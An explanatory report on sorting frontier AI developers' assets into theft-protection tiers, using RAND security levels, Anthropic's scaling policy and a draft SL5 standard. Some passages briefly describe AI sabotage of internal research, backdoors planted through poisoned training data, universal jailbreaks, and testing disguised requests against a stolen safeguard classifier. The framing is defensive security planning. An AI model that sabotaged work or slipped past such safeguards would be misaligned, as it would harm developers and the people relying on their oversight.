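# Classifying frontier AI developers' assets into protection tiers

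## What a protection tier decides

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Its assets include the trained models, the code and data behind them, and many research ideas, test results and plans. The theft of some assets would do serious damage, while others would barely interest a competitor. A protection tier is a group of assets that get the same minimum security because their theft would matter to a similar degree. When a developer assigns an asset to a tier, it decides which attackers it will try to stop, and therefore how much money it will spend and how much inconvenience it will accept.

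Most of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five grades of attacker and five matching grades of defence for one kind of asset, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the method to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, with a parallel set of insight security levels. It came out only in July 2026, so developers have had little time to try those levels in practice.

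### How a model is made, and what a thief gets

A modern AI model is a neural network, software that passes data through many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, developers run examples through the network, measure its mistakes and adjust the weights to make its next answers slightly better. The file of trained weights is, for practical purposes, the model.

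The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Staff first collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the network can learn from. In pre-training, the developer's code feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but mostly continues whatever text a user gives it. The developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions reliably or to refuse dangerous ones.

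In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less computation than training the base model, but a lot of human labour. Customers use the post-trained model, usually inside a larger system with filters that block harmful requests and answers.

A thief could want the weights of either a base model or a post-trained model. The base model is already very expensive to compute, but the post-trained model is ready to use. The difference in value between them has probably grown, because recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from size alone.

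Stealing the file skips nearly all of this work. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone reproducing such a model without stealing it must also find the data and do the research. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and the computing power to run it, and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

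The developer's safeguards give little protection after a theft. Filters run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the stolen weights. The trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, noted that a thief can remove it. The nearest evidence comes from openly released models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall such a model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one monitors them. A stolen model is in much the same position, except that the developer may not know who has it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

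Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen weights file gives the thief immediate use of one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build any.

### From asset to attacker to controls

An asset's protection tier sets the most capable attacker the developer intends to stop, which in turn determines the controls. The developer chooses that attacker by judging how bad the asset's theft would be. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might choose a state intelligence service. It would then have to keep the weights on isolated machines behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave. For the draft of a product announcement, it might choose a casual amateur, and ordinary passwords with a second login step would be enough.

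RAND's work covers the later part of this chain, from attacker to controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an organisation would probably need to secure a given insight against a given adversary. They decline to say which insights deserve that protection. In their example, a developer secures its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. A tier scheme has to make the judgement that RAND leaves open. Developers' published safety frameworks partly do this for weights by tying security requirements to capability thresholds, which are stated model abilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

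RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attackers at the operational capacity with the same number.

| Attacker | Effort on one operation | Typical actors | Matching defence | Some of what the level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs |
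| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers trying their luck | SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
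| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 | A completely isolated network outside production use, eight independent layers |

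The dollar figures cover spending on one operation and exclude the tools and access an attacker already has, which for a state may be the larger part. RAND warns that an intelligence service builds a capability once and reuses it, so each extra target costs it far less than starting from nothing. Even cheap tools can be powerful, such as a $180 USB cable RAND mentions that gives full remote control of a device.

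OC4 and OC5 operations differ in frequency as well as budget. The top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 is therefore guessing whether its asset would be the target of one of those few operations.

OC3 includes both a criminal group with a million dollars and an unhappy researcher who has almost no budget but already has a login. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. As a result, SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

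The match between attackers and defences rests on expert judgement, because nobody can test it by experiment. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from phishing to bribery to armed break-in, and asked experts to help score how feasible each was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack, then adjusted the assignments after further rounds of consultation. Eight of the 38 attacks looked infeasible for anyone below OC4, which is why some defences appear only at the highest levels.

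The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the highest levels ranged from SL3 being enough against every attacker to no system ever seriously hindering an OC5 operation. RAND accordingly writes that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. A developer that assigns SL2 to an asset can therefore be fairly sure what protection it is getting, but the consensus behind SL5 is much weaker.

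The levels are also cumulative, and strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. An attacker can bypass the best-protected systems by stealing a forgotten copy of the weights from a less secure server, so the tier's protections must apply to every copy of an asset, wherever it is.

### Why one level for everything fails

No single level of protection is sensible for everything a developer owns, even though using one would be simpler than sorting assets into tiers and would prevent anyone from putting a file in the wrong tier.

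At the strictest tier, the fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' benchmark for protecting insights includes a ban on remote work, on-site living quarters and restrictions on travel. It also forbids anyone to work across the most sensitive compartments, which are bodies of information open only to named people. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so this last rule would hinder the research itself. Even Thiergart, who advocates much stronger security and co-leads a cross-industry group trying to make SL5 available to American developers, thinks that compartments as strict as those of US government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical.

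It is also doubtful that a developer could reach SL5, the top level, even for a few files. In mid-2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, from informal contact with the companies, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. That guess is well over a year old, but it suggests that company-wide SL5 was then far from ordinary practice.

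Developers can restrict access to weights more tightly than to most assets without stopping research. Most people who use a model never need to read the weight file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that answers queries and resists copying. Engineers have to see source code and design ideas to do their jobs, so a developer can't protect those the same way. Even for weights, RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

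RAND considers SL1, the lowest level, insufficient for reliable security against all but the most trivial attackers, so a developer that applied it to every asset would leave its model weights, the most dangerous file it has, open to any competent criminal. Applying SL3 to everything would protect the weights better, but they would still be exposed to state agencies, and staff whose work nobody would bother to steal would face noticeable constraints.

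Some of the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted wanted strong security and others stressed its cost, but neither group generally disputed the other's point. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular organisation, which depends on what the organisation is protecting. Tiers let a developer make that judgement separately for each group of assets and keep the most disruptive controls for the few people who handle the most dangerous assets.

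Two things limit this freedom. Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require suitable protection for the underlying weights before any insight level counts as met. Some of the higher controls, such as hardened buildings and staff vetting, also take years to put in place, so the developer has to decide on them before it has the asset that needs them.

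### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it. Integrity means keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes, and availability means keeping them working when people need them.

Protection tiers are mostly about confidentiality because the harm that defines them is theft. RAND placed integrity and availability outside the scope of its 2024 report, and the 2026 paper covers them only where they affect secrecy. This is a reasonable way to keep the problem manageable, but an asset's tier can be right for theft and still be no help in deciding how to protect the asset from sabotage.

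Even after a developer has released a model openly, someone who secretly altered the copy it serves to its customers could do a great deal of harm. So could someone who planted examples in the training data to make a later model misbehave on a hidden cue. RAND notes that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of an openly released model, but this is correct only as far as secrecy goes.

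Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as AI systems take over more of AI research. She argues that evenly matched rivals have less to gain from stealing each other's models and a growing incentive to set each other back, perhaps through slow damage that is very hard to detect. She offers no record of such attacks, but her forecast gives a reason why the risk of theft alone could become a poor guide to what needs protection.

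Availability often conflicts with secrecy. At SL5, RAND prioritizes security over uptime to the point that staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical production fault. This will quickly cause problems for a developer with paying customers.

The simplest remedy is to record integrity and availability needs separately from the tier. A published dataset can then be in the lowest tier for theft while only a few named people are allowed to change the copy that the developer trains on.

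## List the assets and choose the unit to classify

A developer can only assign tiers to assets it has listed, and a list that starts from the best-known files will miss many assets a thief might want. Most such assets fall into the eleven kinds described here. Keys and administrator credentials also belong on the list because they give access to other assets.

### What to list

The weights of the newest and most capable models clearly belong on the list. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken during training so that a run can resume after a fault. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model, while one from the first days of a run is worth little. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by three Intel researchers (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), counts gradients and optimizer states among a model's parameters during training. Gradients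 are the latest corrections to the weights, and optimizer states are running statistics that help the training algorithm size the next corrections. A thief who took both along with a checkpoint, and who had the code, data and chips, could continue the run from that point.

Some versions of a model have no safety training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests for dangerous abilities with no safeguards in place. Testing this way requires a version that does not refuse. A thief who steals that version does not have to remove the refusals, though this probably saves only a modest amount of work.

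Stealing an older model or a small, cheap one usually gives a thief less capability, and almost none if anyone can download a better model. These models still belong on the list because their weights may reveal methods the developer still uses. Small models are also quicker to copy and cheaper to run.

Safeguard classifiers are the programs behind the developer's filters. A stolen classifier gives the thief no dangerous ability, but the thief can try disguised requests on it in private until one gets through, then send it to the real service. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the developer's own testers full knowledge of the safeguards to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in, which implies that such knowledge helps an attacker.

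Source code includes the programs that prepare data, run training and serve the model to customers. A thief who steals it gets working software and can learn many of the methods behind it by reading the code. Algorithmic insights are the methods themselves, in whatever form people hold them, and they can improve every later model the thief builds. Datasets include collected text, human-written examples and material that other models have generated. A thief who takes a finished dataset doesn't have to collect and clean the data.

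Evaluation results record how a model performed in tests, including where it failed. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider them highly valuable to an attacker because a list of a model's weak points shows how to attack it. A competitor could also learn from them which experiments worked. Strategic plans include research priorities, chip purchases and release dates. Stealing them would help a rival decide where to spend its money, but would not make its own models more capable.

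Finally, models used inside the company produce answers, step-by-step reasoning and logs of their actions. A thief can use this material to train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. If the internal model does research, its transcripts may also describe new algorithmic insights in plain language.

### Two published inventories

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, name four critical assets:

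- covered models, which are frontier models past a capability threshold that the organisation has chosen for SL5 protection
- AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off)
- outputs, which an attacker could use to distil or reverse-engineer a model

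The Intel researchers divided assets by their role in building and running a model, to help security teams trace how a weakness anywhere in a system could affect the AI in it. Their eight types are inputs, outputs, output details, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step.

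| Asset | Nearest entry in Thiergart and colleagues | Nearest entry in Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier weights | Covered models | Model parameters |
| Checkpoints | Not named | Model parameters, including optimizer states |
| Variants without safety training | Not named | Model parameters, with no separate entry |
| Older and smaller models | Lower-risk models, outside the strictest enclosures | Model parameters, with no separate entry |
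| Safeguard classifiers | Not named | A further model with its own inputs and outputs |
| Source code | Research and software | None |
| Algorithmic insights | Research and software | Hyperparameters, in part |
| Datasets | Inputs | Datasets |
| Evaluation results | Not named | Validation results |
| Strategic plans | Not named | None |
| Outputs and transcripts | Outputs | Outputs and output details |

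The SL5 list is a poor starting point for a full inventory because a model is "covered" only once the organisation has already decided that it needs SL5. Assets missing from the list may still be harmful. A developer could reasonably read "research" to include evaluation results, and a late checkpoint or a variant without safety training could pass the same capability threshold as the finished model.

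Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect integrity and availability, so their list includes inputs. It counts a public web page that the developer trains on as a critical asset, although nobody would gain from stealing it. A developer that copied the list into a tier scheme meant to protect against theft would put public data in its top tier.

The draft sets different rules for different assets even within SL5. Covered weights sit in enclosures that run only approved and signed code, while staff and AI systems do research on a wider isolated network with looser rules about what they may run.

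The Intel list is better for finding assets that a developer might overlook, because it follows assets through data collection, training and deployment. For example, a developer doesn't normally put its training dataset on the servers that answer customers, but the model has memorised part of the dataset, so an attacker can learn about the data by studying the model's behaviour. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore distinguish between reading a whole asset, reading part of it, inferring its properties, and observing when someone uses it. In one of their examples, an attacker works out a model's architecture by timing its responses.

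One entry in their list needs correcting because the examples under validation criteria repeat those under inputs, apparently by mistake. The researchers give better examples elsewhere, such as performance thresholds and rules for stopping training early.

Their list has no separate type for source code or research ideas, and its hyperparameters type covers only some of the know-how behind a model. A frontier developer that used the list would leave out much of what its competitors want. These gaps matter less for a company that builds products on someone else's model, which is the case they mostly have in mind.

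### Why a file is often the wrong unit

Once the list exists, the developer has to decide what unit gets a tier. Weights are fairly simple, because the natural unit is one trained model together with every copy of it. Insights are much harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that exists in code, in internal documentation and in the memory of the people who developed it. An attacker could copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to talk, and a label on the code repository alone covers only the first of these.

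In their fictional company, the number of forms grows quickly. A researcher on the data team asks a colleague how the recipe depends on the mix of training data. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. An attacker now needs only one of those accounts, or the laptop, to get an insight worth, in the example, hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computation. The company has no record of who opened the recipe and cannot find out how many copies exist.

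Controls designed for large files don't help much here either. Thiergart and colleagues state that limiting how fast data can leave works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the same boundary. A training recipe might fit on a page, which would pass through almost any usable limit.

Secrets are even harder to protect in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human intelligence threats (attempts to get information out of people) as highly feasible for attackers at every grade from OC1 to OC5. Twenty people's judgements are limited evidence, but a file label can hardly stop an employee from describing an idea at a conference.

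The insight itself is therefore the better unit to classify. The developer gives it one entry and one tier, and lists under that entry every place it is stored and every team that knows it. When someone copies an insight into a slide deck, the deck takes on the insight's tier. A repository may contain many insights, so it needs at least the protection of the most sensitive one a reader could extract.

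A partial account of an insight can have its own entry. In a more careful version of the same fictional request, the recipe's owners leave out the techniques and send the researcher only what she needs, a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. The summary could go in a lower tier than the recipe, provided that someone who understands the recipe has checked what a reader could work out from the summary.

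How finely to divide the entries is a matter of judgement. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse whole asset types because components differ so much between systems, and they note that control over one component usually gives an attacker weaker control over the whole. For a tier scheme, splitting an entry seems sensible when losing one part would do clearly less damage than losing all of it, and when different people need the different parts. Giving every setting in a recipe its own entry would make the list too long to keep up to date.

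### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and computing power, as well as public machine-learning knowledge unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

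They sort insights into three categories by where they apply:

- Pretraining and training-time insights include new network architectures, ways to keep training stable, better methods of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation.
- Post-training insights improve a base model, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer.
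- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. Quantization, for instance, stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory.

The categories are useful as a checklist for interviewing teams, but the boundaries between them are unclear. The main text lists distillation and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps) as inference insights, while the appendix puts distillation under training and scaffolding under post-training. A scheme that assigned tiers by category would have to settle such cases arbitrarily.

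### One insight through six characteristics

The same researchers describe six characteristics of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an attacker would want it. Suppose a developer has found a better way to filter web pages for training. A small model scores each page for quality, and the developer keeps the pages above a cut-off that varies by subject. Models trained on those pages perform better for the same amount of computation.

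Size is the amount of information a thief has to take, and a small insight is harder to protect than a large one. Two sentences were enough to describe the filtering method. The cut-offs might fill a short table, and the full software could run to thousands of lines. A thief with only the two sentences would still have to find good cut-offs by experiment, so the table may deserve more protection than the general idea.

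Access means who needs the insight to do their job. The data team needs all of it, and the engineers who run the filter need the code and the cut-offs. People planning the next training run may need only the size and make-up of the filtered dataset. Each extra person who has the full method adds another way it could leak.

The medium is where the insight exists. This insight is in a repository, a settings file, a memo comparing cut-offs, perhaps some slides for management, and several people's heads. It is also in the filtered dataset, even though a dataset is not an insight under the definition. A thief could infer much of the rule by comparing the pages the developer kept with the public web.

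Observability is how much an outsider can learn without breaking in. Filtering has low observability because customers would see a better model but have little way of telling that filtering was the cause, though text the model has memorised might offer a few clues. At the other extreme, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as a concept that outsiders easily noticed and reverse-engineered.

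Transferability is how well the insight works elsewhere. Almost any developer that trains on web text could use this filter, whatever its models' architecture, but it would be less useful for training on images.

An insight's shelf life depends on how soon somebody else discovers it and how soon a better method replaces it. The researchers cite C4, a published collection of cleaned web text, as an example of how much filtering choices can affect performance, so the general idea is public and only the scoring model and the cut-offs are secret. Those might keep their value for months, but this is a guess that the developer would have to revisit. The researchers say that insights in general can give an advantage lasting from weeks to years.

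A valuable insight may still be hard to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between strategic value and ease of defence. Their example is attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) weigh how relevant each part of a text is to the others. Participants in their workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

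Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a full set of measures for each insight security level, covering people and documents as well as computers. They do not match each type of insight to its own controls, such as repository restrictions for data methods, because one insight often exists in several forms at once, each with different security characteristics. Repository restrictions would protect the filtering code but leave the memo, the slides and the data team's conversations exposed.

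## Start from the lines that published frameworks draw

Once a developer has listed its assets, it can take its first tier boundaries from published frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Anyone who borrows a line should record its version and date. Five versions of Anthropic's framework took effect between February and July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its models neared a critical threshold for cyber ability. Each company also draws its own lines, so Anthropic's are not evidence of where OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon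 would put the same asset.

### Anthropic's four triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means harms such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic lists its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The RAND levels appear in the recommendations, which makes these easy to mistake for promises.

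Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and enough skill at subterfuge to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields that matter for international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

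Anthropic's strongest promise for its weights is to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic already runs, including security controls and filters against misuse.

| Publisher and trigger | Assets named for protection | What the publisher promises | What the publisher recommends | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Weights | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Under ASL-3, sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state |
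| Anthropic: help with new chemical or biological weapons | Weights | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 | From the recommendation, actors bound by a credible shared safety regime |
| Anthropic: AI systems able to sabotage important work | None against theft | Public reports on abilities, monitoring and risk | Limits on the AI systems, code review, monitoring | None named; the concern is the AI itself |
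| Anthropic: automated AI research | Weights | Security research, full logs of critical AI development, outside review; no level | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive | From the recommendation, actors bound by a credible shared safety regime |
| SL5 Standard: a threshold that the organisation sets | Covered models, research and software, inputs, outputs | Nothing, as it is a draft standard | SL5 | No measures yet aimed specifically at misaligned AI |

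Earlier versions of the policy listed the required controls for each safety level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for abilities that do not exist yet, and now asks for a strong argument that particular kinds of attacker will not succeed. This partly suits a tier scheme, because the choice of attacker determines the controls. But Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and a security team eventually needs to know which controls to install.

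The recommendations could become binding on Anthropic in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development to meet that requirement for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying development if necessary. Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. A developer comparing itself with Anthropic should therefore treat ASL-3 as the level Anthropic has promised to meet and SL4 as one it aspires to.

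The SL4 recommendation for automated research is also hard to reconcile with RAND's scale. Anthropic wants a strong argument that stealing weights would not make any team, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4. But a model that could automate AI research seems a likely target for an OC5 operation, which SL4 is not designed to stop.

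Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5, one level above what Anthropic sets for nearly the same trigger. Anthropic leaves room to go higher, because it would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime. Anyone adopting Anthropic's level should first decide who that attacker is.

### Why ASL-3 leaves out insiders

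ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 sound alike but differ on insiders. RAND's SL3 includes defences against disgruntled employees. In May 2025 Anthropic specified that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Until then it had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers it considered. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the overall risk. For automated AI research, its concern at the time was mostly AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stealing weights.

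The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private. But an insider who posted the weights online would give many people an unguarded model at once, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. The company could not undo the release the way it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic may still be right that the chance of this is small, but that is a judgement about its own staff, and other developers can't assume it holds for theirs.

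Anthropic's view of automated research has since changed. In version 3.4 it recommends that the industry guard against theft of weights at this threshold, and that developers restrict even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Such a central log would itself be a valuable asset, so a developer that builds one should add it to the inventory.

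### A trigger that does not point to a file

Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

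Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years of normal progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and become three times as efficient with it, the combined improvement is ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because progress may not rise in proportion to the work put into it.

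On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article about the filing, reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

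The two statements are compatible, but they create a practical problem for anyone assigning tiers. A threshold for weapons applies to a particular model, so the developer knows which weights need stronger security. Because a threshold for the pace of research applies to the whole company, it doesn't identify which file should move to a higher tier, and the models that justify the decision may not exist yet.

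A tier scheme that uses such a trigger needs its own rule for which assets move to a higher tier. It could raise the most capable internal model and every model still in training. Or it could raise whatever is causing the acceleration, which could include research methods as well as weights. The second option seems to target the danger more directly, but it requires the developer to know the cause.

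Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the threshold has been met. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the private version of that assessment and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

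A trigger this close to the measured value is a poor sole basis for changing tiers, because a developer that waited for certainty would probably start its security upgrades late. Anthropic itself suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

### Weights get a level and other assets mostly do not

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework names only weights as a possible target of theft. It assigns no security level to source code, algorithmic insights, datasets or strategic plans. It is also unclear how the framework treats some weights. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that cover its publicly deployed models and certain models it uses internally, but a report would not have to include a late checkpoint that nobody has put to use.

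Anthropic does treat other information as sensitive. It can redact the public version of a Risk Report to protect technical details of its models, its training methods and its trade secrets. It can also redact material that someone could use to cause harm, or that it is legally required to withhold. Outside reviewers must keep model architecture, cost and size confidential.

Anthropic shares its Risk Reports in something close to tiers. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public receives a more heavily redacted one. Until July 2026, Anthropic was supposed to give the complete text to all regular-clearance staff. It narrowed the group because the company was growing and some information that mattered to the risk assessment might be too sensitive to share with all of them.

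Another developer could copy this arrangement for its evaluation results. The arrangement only determines who may read a document, so the developer would still have to choose which attackers the document's storage must withstand.

An older plan covered more kinds of asset. On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a non-binding October 2024 description of the security it intended to build for ASL-3. The company planned several clearance levels, a data classification, and permissions for each role to govern access to sensitive assets, "including training techniques and hyperparameters". It also planned to separate assets into compartments by type and to monitor access to both weights and "high value IP".

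Anthropic's planned controls for weights were more specific. Staff would get only temporary access, and only after giving a reason, logging in with a hardware device and getting another employee's approval. Researchers would use tools that did not give them direct access to the weights file. Anthropic also planned decoys, including fake weights, to detect intruders.

The plan is evidence that Anthropic intended its internal classification to cover more than weights, and Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place. It did not publish the classification, so outsiders cannot tell from the plan whether a training recipe would rank above or below a small model's weights, or which attackers the recipe's protection should stop.

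A developer that models its tiers on Anthropic's policy also has to check them against the text of California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and against New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI where they apply to it. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. Where SB 53 sets specific thresholds for such terms, Anthropic addresses them in separate compliance documents.

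### The SL5 Standard puts weights in an inner enclosure

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) separates the enclosures for covered weights, called Weight Enclaves, from the wider isolated network where research happens. It places all work that needs direct access to a covered model's weights inside these enclaves. This includes training the model, running it and studying its internal workings.

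Because an enclave runs only approved and signed code, staff may not write and run code interactively there. On the wider network, a covered model can write and run experiments without full human review, as long as they run in a confined environment with few privileges. The wider network can also connect several buildings, including remote offices. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

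An enclave has to fit in a single facility. Staff have to use encrypted physical media to move out more data than the limit on outgoing traffic allows. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, since the machines constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry the updates between sites once a day. They leave open whether long-distance connections can be made secure enough against a state.

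Two assets in a tier scheme can need protection from the same attacker and still need different working conditions. Weights can stay behind a narrow, heavily guarded access point, while researchers have to share their work with each other. A developer could copy this division at a lower level of security, with separate rules for where weights are used and where ideas are discussed.

The division also leaves insights less protected than weights, because anyone working on the wider network might see a valuable training method.

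### Five staff levels that may collapse into one

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview the employee and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

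The obligations increase too. People at SenL-3 have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 have to give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Any sensitive operation on the weights needs two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

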